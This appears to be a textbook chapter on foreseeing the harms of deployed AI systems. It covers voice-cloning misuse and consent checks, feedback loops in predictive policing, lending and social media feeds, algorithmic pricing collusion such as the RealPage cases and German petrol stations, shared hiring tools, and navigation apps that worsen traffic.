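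Recorded consent seems the best starting point for voice cloning. It protects people who have never heard of the service and is little trouble for most customers. The serious exception is a patient who can no longer speak but has old recordings. A company could let a doctor or speech therapist vouch for such patients, though this would take some staff time. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* lists recorded consent among Consumer Reports' recommendations, along with credit card details, identity checks and watermarks (hidden signals that mark audio as synthetic).

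Rate limits and logs protect less against this kind of abuse than they seem to. The Biden call needed only one recording, which somebody could play to thousands of people, so a rate limit at the cloning service would not have stopped it. A log can help investigators and may deter people who fear exposure, but if a company does not know who its customers are, the log may lead only to a throwaway email address.

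Restricted access makes more sense when a single success could kill many people. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues showed that people could use a model for predicting toxicity to design poisons. They recommended that developers offer such models through a controlled online interface, with code and data available on request. They also called for a hotline for reporting suspected abuse, a code of conduct for the field and better ethics training for science students. A controlled interface is somewhat less convenient for honest chemists, but there are few enough of them that a developer can check who they are.

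### Preventing misuse and preserving use

Hoffmann calls the central difficulty the misuse-use trade-off, in which safeguards that prevent abuse also tend to make a system worse for everyone else. Stopping a language model from writing fraudulent emails will probably block some ordinary emails too, because AI models usually cannot detect a user's intent. A voice service that screens text has the same problem, since a scriptwriter might have a good reason to request lines for a frightened grandchild.

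Even a good filter can block more honest requests than malicious ones. In a 2024 interview quoted by Fortune, the chief executive of ElevenLabs said that 99% of the uses it saw were positive. If the same share held for a service with 100,000 requests, 1,000 would be malicious. A filter that stops 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly stops 2% of the honest ones would block 900 malicious requests and 1,980 honest ones. If the abusers then reworded their scripts and the filter caught only half of them, it would block 500 malicious requests and still block 1,980 honest ones. After release, a developer therefore has to keep measuring the share of malicious requests and the share of honest requests that the filter blocks.

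Whether the 1,980 errors are acceptable depends on what happens to the people wrongly blocked. The errors are a nuisance if staff can clear an honest request within an hour, but they could seriously harm people who rely on the service for their work if the company closes accounts automatically. Atherton's list includes a July 2026 case in which automated moderation on the chat platform Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless pictures.

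Deliberate abuse is easier to foresee in narrow systems than in general ones. The developer of a general model has to guess users' intentions across thousands of tasks, but the developer of a voice-cloning tool can separate most honest requests from most malicious ones by checking whether the speaker consented. Search ranking has no comparable check, which is partly why its abuse is harder to prevent.

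### Who should carry the burden

The Consumer Federation of America argues that developers should foresee deliberate abuse. Its complaint relies on US consumer law, which treats a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. A woman whose voice a stranger copies is not a customer of the service and cannot opt out. The federation also argues that identity checks are cheap and widely available, and that Speechify invited abuse by advertising that users could "clone anyone's voice in seconds".

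Those who favour downstream defences, such as checks by banks and phone companies, reply that developers cannot anticipate every abuse. A fraudster rejected by one service can also use a laxer one or freely available software. The FBI's figures partly support this view. A bank's check on an unusual payment works equally well whether or not the caller used a cloned voice. Because complaints that mention AI account for only about 4% of reported losses, such a check protects many more people than a voice company could.

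But downstream defences also have large gaps. About three-quarters of the AI-related losses involved cryptocurrency, which is usually very hard to recover. Legal action recovers little. Since adopting a rule against impersonation in 2024, the FTC has obtained just over $70 million for victims, which is about 2% of what people reported losing to impostors in 2025 alone.

The two positions are compatible, because only the cloning service can ask for the speaker's consent and only the bank can delay the payment. A legal minimum for consent checks would be better than leaving them to each company, since a careful provider may otherwise lose customers to a careless one. The developer's share of responsibility should grow when nobody downstream can stop or reverse the harm. A bank may be able to recall a transfer, but a hospital may not be able to save someone who has been poisoned, so developers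 should accept much tighter limits on who can use models that could help design poisons.

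## Foreseeing how a system changes the people and data it measures

Fraudsters change their behaviour to defeat a system, but people who mean no harm also respond to it, and their responses alter the records that the developer later uses to retrain or judge it. A feedback loop forms when a prediction leads to an action, the action changes the records, and those records are then used to train the system or seem to confirm its predictions. The live sepsis alerts at the four US health systems may have created a mild feedback loop by prompting clinicians to place orders that counted as signs of sepsis.

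### Two districts with almost equal crime

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. Suppose a police force has ten patrols and two districts, East and West. West has slightly more crime, so each patrol records 11 incidents a week there and 10 in East. By chance, the records begin with 105 incidents in East and 100 in West. Each week the software sends eight patrols to the district with more recorded crime and two to the other.

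| | New records in East | New records in West | Total in East | Total in West | East's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 105 | 100 | 51% |
| Week 1 | 80 | 22 | 185 | 122 | 60% |
| Week 2 | 80 | 22 | 265 | 144 | 65% |
| Week 3 | 80 | 22 | 345 | 166 | 68% |
| Week 4 | 80 | 22 | 425 | 188 | 69% |

After four weeks East seems to have more than twice as much crime as West, although it has less. The usual accuracy test, which compares each forecast with the following week's records, would not expose the mistake. An analyst would find 78% of recorded incidents in the district the software had picked, because most of the officers were looking there.

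The force could still work out the truth if it had counted its patrols. Eighty incidents from eight patrols is 10 per patrol, and 22 from two patrols is 11 per patrol.

### The urn model and its correction

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed a gentler rule, under which a district with 60% of the records has a 60% chance of the next patrol. They represented the records as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each district. Each day the police draw a ball at random, put it back and patrol the district it stands for. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour, which makes a return visit more likely.

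When the two districts have the same crime rate, the split between colours eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting records and on luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with 100 of each, the split will probably settle between 43% and 57%. The software doesn't learn in either case that the districts have the same crime rate.

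When the rates differ, the split keeps moving. Write *n* for the number of balls a district has and *λ* for the chance that a visit there finds a crime:

B's share of new records = (n_B × λ_B) ÷ (n_A × λ_A + n_B × λ_B)

Suppose a police visit finds a crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B. If patrols are split equally, B supplies 52.4% of new records, which matches its share of the crime. But those records bring more patrols to B. Once B gets 52.4% of patrols, it supplies 54.8% of new records, and its share keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run every patrol goes to B.

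When districts are this similar, the split changes very slowly. On the average path from 50 balls each, the police would record about 7,100 more incidents before the split reached 60–40, and more than a trillion before it reached 90–10. The split changes faster when crime rates differ more or when the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts in Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and let old records gradually disappear. Over 1,000 days the model moved towards sending every patrol to the first district, although sending 56.7% of patrols there would have matched its share of the crime.

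Reports from residents weaken the loop because people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If such reports carried half the weight in the record and reflected true crime rates, the paper's formula would give the busier Oakland district about 60% of patrols, which is still wrong, but only slightly.

A police force can correct its data by discounting the incidents that officers find in places they visit often, but not the incidents that residents report. Suppose officers spend 90 days in area A and 10 in area B, and find one incident a day in each. They record 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. Ensign and colleagues would discard 90% of A's incidents and 10% of B's, at random, which leaves nine in each. The force could instead give each incident a weight that falls as patrols increase, which would waste less data.

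A police force can filter its data this way without access to the software's inner workings. In simulations with PredPol, a widely used commercial product, the filtered version gave forecasts that fluctuated around the correct split. But the method assumes that officers find crime, and residents report it, at rates that reflect how much there is. The correction may fail if officers search people more readily in one district, and it cannot help with a district that nobody patrols.

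### Evidence from Oakland and Los Angeles

The Oakland figures come from a 2016 simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They gave PredPol's published algorithm the city's drug crime records and compared its suggestions with estimates of drug use based on public health surveys. The records differed greatly from the estimates. In Ensign and colleagues' data, the top district had 609 recorded incidents and a randomly chosen district had seven, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the top district.

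According to The Markup (2021), the simulation showed that the software would have disproportionately targeted black and Latino neighbourhoods. PredPol responded to such criticism by saying that its algorithm did not use data on race. That defence is weak if crime records already reflect where police chose to look.

The simulation did not use any forecasts that PredPol had given to a police force. It also assumed that people commit drug offences near home. Lum and Isaac's organisation, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), considers this reasonable because about 65% of the incidents were for possession. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) adds that the feedback loop appears even if the resulting estimates of where drug offences happen are wrong. If officers find extra crime wherever the software sends them, the software will send them there more often.

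A real trial seems at first to contradict this. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from 510 days in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 small target areas, made by either the same kind of algorithm or a police analyst. The choice was random, and the officers did not know which had made the map.

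Each ethnic group's share of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and the other days. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on algorithm days, but the algorithm had also picked places with more crime. The share of crimes that led to an arrest was about the same on both kinds of day in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in the third, at 8.5% against 14.9%. That comparison is somewhat less reassuring than it looks, because having more officers in an area can also increase the amount of crime recorded there.

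The trial could detect whether using an algorithm's map instead of an analyst's changed whom police arrested that day, but not a feedback loop that built up over months. Days with either map took place in the same divisions and added to the same crime history, so any distortion in the records would have affected both. The trial would also have found no difference if the algorithm was as biased as the analysts' maps. The study had no data on stops and searches, and Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop the algorithm.

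The types of crime in the data better explain why the two studies' findings differ. The Los Angeles software used burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report, while the Oakland simulation used drug offences, which officers mostly find themselves. Brantingham and colleagues accept that pessimism may be warranted if police apply the method to arrests or to offences where officers have more discretion. The two studies are therefore compatible. A force considering such software should first find out how much of its data comes from its own patrols.

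### Performative prediction

Perdomo and colleagues put the general problem into mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Most machine learning assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution, meaning a stable pattern of people and outcomes. In performative prediction, the pattern depends on which model is in use. The theory needs five symbols:

- **θ** (theta) is the model's settings, which can be millions of numbers or just one.
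- **D(θ)** is the distribution of cases and outcomes that appears once the model with settings θ is in use.
- **z** is one case from that distribution, including its outcome.
- **ℓ(z; θ)** is the loss, a penalty for how wrong the model is about case z.
- **PR(θ)** is the performative risk, the model's average loss on the data that it helps to produce.

In symbols:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

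A model is stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from deploying it, so retraining on that data gives the same model again. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data its own deployment produces. The model with the lowest performative risk is the best one, but it need not be stable.

A loan example shows why. A lender predicts a single default rate, θ, for a group of similar borrowers and charges them more interest when θ is higher. Higher interest makes the loan harder to repay, so the share who default is 6% + 0.4 × θ. The loss is the squared difference between θ and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. Retraining minimizes this loss by setting θ to the default rate the lender last observed. The last two columns show the case where interest has a stronger effect and the share is 6% + 1.2 × θ.

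| Round | Prediction, weaker effect | Actual defaults | Prediction, stronger effect | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 20.4% |
| 3 | 9.2% | 9.7% | 20.4% | 30.5% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 9.9% | 30.5% | 42.6% |

With the weaker effect, the prediction approaches 10%, and each round of retraining shrinks the remaining gap to 40% of its previous size. With the stronger effect, the prediction rises until almost nobody can repay. In this example, retraining settles only if the number multiplying θ is below 1.

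Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version with three conditions. The loss must change smoothly and be strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), and the data must not shift too much when the model changes a little. Retraining then converges on a stable model, and the gap to that model shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round. If any condition fails, retraining may never settle.

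A stable model can still do harm. When the lender predicts that 10% of borrowers will default and sets interest rates accordingly, 10% do. Its records show an accurate forecast, but only 6% would have defaulted if it had predicted zero and charged lower rates, so the prediction raised the default rate by four percentage points.

The best model in this example, judged only by prediction error, predicts a default rate of 0%. That prediction is wrong, but the model's performative risk is 0.06, compared with 0.09 for the stable model, because fewer defaults leave less to get wrong. The lender might lose money on such low-interest loans. If very high interest made every borrower default, a prediction of 100% would have no error at all. A lender that wants fewer defaults has to include that in the system's goal, because accuracy alone could reward the system for driving borrowers into predictable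 default.

More recent work has relaxed the third condition. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods that update the model as data arrive reaches stability however the data change in response to the model. The stable result may be a mixture of models, from which the developer picks one at random each time. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) looks for ways to reach stability with few releases, which is useful when each release is a trial on real people. Neither result ensures that the stable outcome is good for borrowers.

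### Recommendation feeds

Social media feeds rank posts partly by how likely a user is to click, comment or share, and then learn from how the user responds to the posts they show. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a common fear that when people respond to posts that match their politics, the feed will show them more of the same and they will grow more hostile to the other side. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) shows in a mathematical model that such ranking can have this effect, but only experiments can show whether it does in practice.

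Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the first large experiments with outside academics during the 2020 US election. In one, Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that these users were less active and that on Facebook they saw much more content from untrustworthy sources but much less uncivil content. They did not become significantly less polarised. In another experiment, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced the share of content from politically like-minded sources in users' feeds from 53.7% to 36.2%.

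Three later experiments did not need a platform's cooperation. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues did the same on three platforms. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid people to use either X's ranked feed or its chronological one. The table shows how each change affected hostility between parties, which researchers often measure by asking people how warmly they feel towards each party, from 0 to 100 degrees.

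| Experiment | Platform and period | People | Change to the feed | Effect on hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, three months in 2020 | 23,377 | A third less from like-minded sources | None measurable |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, seven weeks in 2023 | 4,965 | Ranked or chronological | None significant |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, one week in 2024 | 1,256 | Fewer or more hostile political posts | Feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer with fewer, 2.5 colder with more |
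| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, six months in 2024–25 | 9,386 | Five rankings meant to reduce division or inform | Gap between feelings for the two parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another). Stray and colleagues found an effect of 0.027 on their overall index, which could easily have gone undetected in the 2020 experiment. The changes to the feeds also differed. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts directly, while a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out.

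The results also depend on whether researchers switch the ranking on or off. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations, though their hostility did not change. People who moved the other way showed no such shift. A feedback loop probably explains the difference. The ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and those accounts stayed on their lists. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not switched.

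This could explain why turning off the ranking had so little effect on Facebook users in 2020, since they had already built their lists of friends and pages while it was on. The evidence is not conclusive, because people on X had chosen their original setting themselves, and the quarter who chose the chronological feed may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

Platforms also change while researchers study them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the 2020 election. Guess and colleagues had found that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during the emergency period, so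 part of the ranked feed's advantage may have been temporary. Timing matters even without such changes. In a simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed increased engagement in about a third of months, but a seven-week trial would cover only one or two months.

The 2026 results give platforms some reason to try other rankings, but the gains are small. Stray and colleagues measured ten main outcomes and found significant changes in three. Hostility fell slightly, time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day while time on Facebook and Reddit fell, and users reported slightly worse experiences. Empathy for the other side and support for political violence did not measurably change.

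None of these experiments tested the whole loop, because each changed the feeds of only a few thousand people while politicians and journalists kept writing for the millions whose feeds stayed the same. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the term "decoupled performative risk" for the loss of one model on data that another model produced, which is close to what the feed experiments measured. Stray and colleagues expect a larger benefit if a whole platform changed its ranking, since writers would have less reason to provoke outrage. That is plausible, but writers might also learn to make outrage look constructive.

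### What a designer can do

The designer first maps the feedback loop by writing down, for each prediction, what people will do because of it, how that will change the records, and what evidence the system does not influence.

| System | Action | How the record changes | More independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol software | Officers visit one district more | They find more incidents there | Calls from residents |
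| Loan model | The lender charges more or refuses | More borrowers default, and nobody learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid | Repayments by applicants who got standard terms at random |
| Feed ranking | Some posts appear first | Users click on them and follow their writers | Clicks on posts shown in random order |
| Sepsis alert | A doctor orders tests and antibiotics | More patients meet the definition of sepsis | Records from a silent trial |

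The last column is rarely perfect. For example, residents may call more often when they see officers nearby, or less often if they distrust the officers.

A simple simulation can then show whether a small error will fade or grow. The two-district example fits in a spreadsheet. The designer should run the simulation from several different sets of records, including some that are wrong, and vary how strongly people respond to the predictions. If a plausible response makes the records diverge, the system needs a safeguard before release. The simulation cannot show which response is realistic. The lender, for instance, does not know in advance that the multiplier is 0.4.

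A randomized experiment can measure how much a lender's prediction affects defaults. The lender could charge one random group interest based on a predicted default rate of 10%, and give another a discount based on a predicted rate of 5%. If 10% of the first group and 8% of the second default, the five-point difference in prediction has caused a two-point difference in defaults, a ratio of 0.4. The lender would need about 1,600 borrowers in each group to distinguish that difference from chance. Because the experiment uses discounts, no borrower pays extra for it.

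After release, the designer should keep a small share of cases outside the feedback loop. The police force could send one patrol a week to each district whatever the software recommends, and choose the streets and hours at random. Data from these patrols would quickly expose large errors, which do most of the harm. The data could disprove the false two-to-one lead for East within two or three weeks, although showing that West has 10% more crime than East would take about 84 weeks.

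Choosing some cases at random means that some patrols will go where they are less useful and some loans will go to people who cannot repay. A lender can limit its losses by choosing these applicants from just below its usual cut-off and keeping their loans small. A hospital should not withhold a working sepsis alert from randomly chosen patients without an ethical review, so the records from its silent trial are especially valuable.

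Finally, the designer should label data according to whether the system helped to produce them. Each record should include the model version, the score, the action that followed and how likely that action was. A police record should also show whether an officer found the incident or a resident reported it. An analyst can then apply Ensign and colleagues' correction, retrain on the independent cases alone, or check whether a model that looks accurate overall is also accurate on the random sample. The force has to log how likely a patrol was each day from the first day of use, because this can't be worked out from incident records alone.

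## Foreseeing the effects of many organisations using similar systems

A deployer that keeps some cases outside its system can measure how the system changes its records. This test cannot show what will happen when competitors adopt similar software, because they carry on as before during the test. Suppose a petrol station tries a pricing program while people still set prices at nearby stations. If those stations later buy such programs too, the programs will respond to one another, and prices may settle at a level the trial never reached.

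A single firm may also be unable to prevent the harm, because it can lose business if it gives up the software while its competitors keep using it. This competitive pressure makes the harm a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense.

### Pricing programs that learn to charge more

Economists define collusion as a scheme in which firms keep prices above the competitive level by punishing any firm that undercuts the others, so high prices alone are not enough. Suppose two firms each earn $10 a day at a high price and $6 a day at the competitive one. A firm that undercuts its rival earns $14 on the first day. If the rival then cuts its own price for five days, the firm that undercut earns $6 on each of those days, for a total of $44 over the six days. It would have earned $60 by leaving its price alone.

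Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could learn such a scheme by themselves. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how much profit it expects, now and later, from each price it could charge after each recent combination of prices. It usually picks the price with the highest value and sometimes tries one at random. After each round it updates one entry:

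new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this round + δ × best value available next round)

Here α is the weight the program gives to new experience and δ is the weight it gives to future profit. If the old value is 100, α is 0.1, this round's profit is 12, δ is 0.95 and the best value next round is 100, the new value is 90 + 0.1 × (12 + 95), or 100.7. This increase makes the program slightly more likely to charge that price in that situation.

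The main experiment simulated a market 1,000 times with two identical firms, each using a program to set its prices. The programs could not communicate, and they had no instructions to collude and no information about how the market worked. They typically settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. When one program cut its price, the other responded with cuts of its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Collusion weakened as the number of firms rose but was still substantial with three or four.

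### Whether the simulations are realistic

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) puts the figure at about a million and compares it with a market in which prices change about once an hour, where that many rounds would take about 114 years. Calvano and colleagues accept that speed is an open issue, but point out that their programs began raising prices long before they finished learning.

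A company could save time by training its program in a simulated market first. But *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a research review, cites a study in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to the market. The review also found little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing, and cites work in which programs that experimented enough did not collude.

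In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) question whether the threat of punishment keeps prices high. They repeated the simulation and found the same high prices and apparent punishment. They then switched off learning and tested the finished programs. The punishment deterred only price cuts that no profit-maximising firm would choose. Other cuts would have been profitable, but the programs never tried them.

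This matters because Calvano and colleagues had argued that companies would soon drop a program that missed easy profits. If the newer analysis is right, a better program might undercut its rivals and bring prices down. Until somebody deploys one, customers pay the high price whatever its cause. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) also warns that a regulator who tests programs for signs of punishment could miss the problem.

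### What happened at German petrol stations

Stephanie Assad and three colleagues studied a real market, petrol retail in Germany, where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. German stations have to disclose their prices, so the researchers could follow each station closely, but they could not see which ones had bought the software. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that the team inferred this from sudden changes in four habits, such as how often a station changed its price and how fast it responded to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two habits changed within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test.

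An early version of the study compared places with two competing stations:

| Stations using the software | Change in the market's profit margin |
|---|---|
| Neither | Baseline |
| One | None |
| Both | 28% higher |

A station operator who tried the software before a rival did would therefore have learned almost nothing about its eventual effect on drivers. In the later version, margins were almost 40% higher in two- and three-station markets where every station had adopted the software than in similar markets where none had. The size of the effect is less certain than the pattern, because the estimate depends on the method and the markets included.

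Stations might have adopted the software because their margins were about to rise anyway. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted it, since head offices often help pay for new technology. The effect was much weaker at stations with no local competitor. If the software had only helped stations judge demand, margins should have risen there too. After adoption, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

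This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, but it does not show that the programs colluded in the way Calvano's did. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies involved. They also could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same product, though this is quite possible because Harrington (2024) reports that one supplier, a2i Systems, had sold its software widely in Germany.

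### Software that pools rivals' data

Some pricing programs track competitors' public prices, while others use confidential data that competing firms send to a shared supplier, whose software recommends a price to each firm. The difference matters a great deal in US law, where a price-fixing case requires an agreement. High prices that arise without any communication between firms are generally lawful.

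RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords across the United States. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that two RealPage products used competing landlords' private data on new leases, renewal offers and expected vacancies. It also alleges that built-in rules pushed rents higher than a competitive market would, and that RealPage and the landlords knew the software would align rents.

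Under the federal settlement, RealPage generally may not use competitors' private data to calculate rents. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. The software must not make it hard for landlords to reject a recommendation, and a monitor will check compliance for three years. Newsday reported that RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no damages in that case. The court gave the settlement final approval in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

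*Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in a class action that renters brought against RealPage and about 50 large landlords. A group of states is still suing RealPage in a separate case. *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) reports that a court refused to dismiss the states' case around the start of October.

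A case about Atlantic City casino-hotels shows where courts may draw the line. Guests allege that the hotels sent current, private data on prices and occupancy to Rainmaker, a program owned by the software company Cendyn, and accepted its recommended rates 90% of the time. They say the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. A casino-hotel would normally cut its rates when rooms are empty, because guests also gamble.

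A trial judge dismissed the case, but the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026) reversed that decision in July. The appeals court assumed, as courts must at this stage, that the guests' factual claims were true, and held that they plausibly described an agreement. It did not find that the hotels had fixed prices, and the guests still have to prove the agreement. In October the court declined to rehear the case, as Mealey's (2026) reported.

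Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) notes that this was the first federal appeals court to let such a claim survive a motion to dismiss. A year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a case involving Las Vegas hotels and the same supplier. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that claims can proceed if they allege that competitors pooled private, sensitive data, and will otherwise fail.

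Critics of such lawsuits told the Third Circuit that firms do not conspire just because they use the same spreadsheet formulas. The court agreed, but said these allegations went much further. To apply this distinction, a deployer can ask its supplier whose data go into each recommendation. The answer isn't enough to predict whether prices will rise, however. The RealPage settlement would have done little about the German stations, where software could read competitors' prices from public data.

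### When employers share a screening tool

Shared software can also cause harm outside pricing. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that employers can all make worse hires after adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

Suppose two employers are each hiring one person from the same pool, which contains one outstanding applicant. Each employer's own reviewers have a 50% chance of recognising her, and their mistakes are independent. A commercial tool has a 70% chance of recognising her. If the reviewers or the tool miss her, they rank her last. The employers make their offers in random order, and she accepts any offer she gets.

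| | Chance that employer A hires her | Chance that employer B hires her | Chance that somebody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own reviewers | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Only A uses the tool | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Both use the tool | 35% | 35% | 70% |

Without the tool, both employers' reviewers reject her 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). When both employers use the tool, a single mistake makes both reject her, which happens 30% of the time.

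Adopting the tool makes sense for each employer whatever the other does. It raises A's chance from 37.5% to 52.5% if B has not adopted it, and from 32.5% to 35% if B has. But when both adopt it, each has a 35% chance, down from 37.5% when neither used it. A trial at A alone would have shown a gain of 15 percentage points. If A later went back to its own reviewers, its chance would fall to 32.5%, and most of the benefit would go to B.

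The result depends on how accurate the tool is and how much people's judgements vary. A tool with an 80% chance of recognising her would leave both employers better off. Human reviewers may also share prejudices. Their mistakes would then overlap, and the old system would have less than a 75% chance of recognising her. An employer therefore cannot assume that a shared tool does harm, but the tool's accuracy is not enough to rule harm out.

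### Evidence on people rejected everywhere

In *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Connor Toups and colleagues (2023) compared commercial systems that process images, speech and text. Some people received wrong results from every available system. When one system improved, it mainly helped people whom another system already handled correctly. The study shows that failures overlap, but because none of these systems screened job applicants, it doesn't show how many people lose work as a result. Buying from a different supplier may not help much, since Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022) found in *Picking on the Same Person?* that models trained on the same data tended to fail the same individuals.

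The best-known hiring case is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and every employer turned him down. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let his age-discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday denies that its software discriminates.

A run of rejections is weak evidence by itself that employers' systems share a fault. If each application had an independent 2% chance of success, about 13% of people who applied for 100 jobs would be rejected for all of them. Several employers can also reject the same applicant because they correctly agree that the person is unsuitable. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing decisions across employers and checking a sample of the rejected applicants by another method. Each employer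 sees only its own decisions, but a supplier may hold records from hundreds of employers and could compare them.

### Route advice that slows everyone down

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can lengthen every driver's journey. A navigation app can have the same effect by telling drivers about a road that few of them knew.

Suppose 3,000 people drive from a suburb to a city each morning. One route crosses the east bridge and then follows a motorway. The other follows a different motorway and then crosses the west bridge. Each motorway takes 35 minutes. Each bridge takes one minute for every 100 cars that use it. With 1,500 drivers on each route, everyone's journey takes 15 + 35 = 50 minutes.

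A back street that takes two minutes to drive links the two bridges, so a driver can cross both and avoid the motorways. The first driver to learn this from an app gets to work in 15 + 2 + 15 = 32 minutes. Each additional driver who takes the back street adds traffic to both bridges.

| Share of drivers with the app | Journey with the app | Journey without it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
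| 10% | 35 minutes | 51.5 minutes | 49.9 minutes |
| 50% | 47 minutes | 57.5 minutes | 52.3 minutes |
| Everyone | 62 minutes | – | 62 minutes |

Once more than 60% of drivers have the app, even those drivers' journeys take longer than they did before it existed. No driver gains by ignoring it, because going back to a motorway would take 65 minutes. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Informational Braess' Paradox* that telling some drivers about extra routes can lengthen those drivers' own journeys.

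Evidence from real roads is suggestive. When New York closed 42nd Street on Earth Day in 1990, officials said that traffic improved, but the closure lasted only one Sunday. Hyejin Youn and colleagues (2008), in *Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, simulated drivers on maps of Boston, London and New York and found that closing certain streets could shorten journeys. Real closures also change how much people drive. Sally Cairns and colleagues (2002), in *Disappearing Traffic?*, reviewed more than 70 cases in which cities had reduced road space. In half of them, over a tenth of the affected traffic did not reappear on nearby roads. Journeys may therefore be faster after a closure only because some people stayed at home.

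It is easier to show that apps move traffic onto streets not built for it. Leonia, a small town in New Jersey near a busy bridge to New York, barred non-residents from about 60 streets at rush hour in January 2018 because apps were sending commuters through them. The extra traffic harmed residents, but it does not show that commuters' journeys became longer overall. Apps can also shorten journeys by steering drivers around a crash.

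### What each kind of evidence can foresee

Simulation is the only one of these methods that can show the effects of wide adoption before it happens. A team can change the share of users from 10% to 100% in a spreadsheet and see whether the benefit shrinks or reverses. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) recommends simulation and scenario mapping for structural risks in general. The weakness of simulation is that its results depend on assumptions about behaviour. Calvano's simulations correctly suggested that pricing programs could weaken competition, but nobody could have derived the 28% from them.

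Market data can measure the real effect, but only once it is already costing people money. The German study also relied on an unusual law that makes every station's prices public. No comparable record exists for job applications, and navigation companies hold most of the data on their users' routes.

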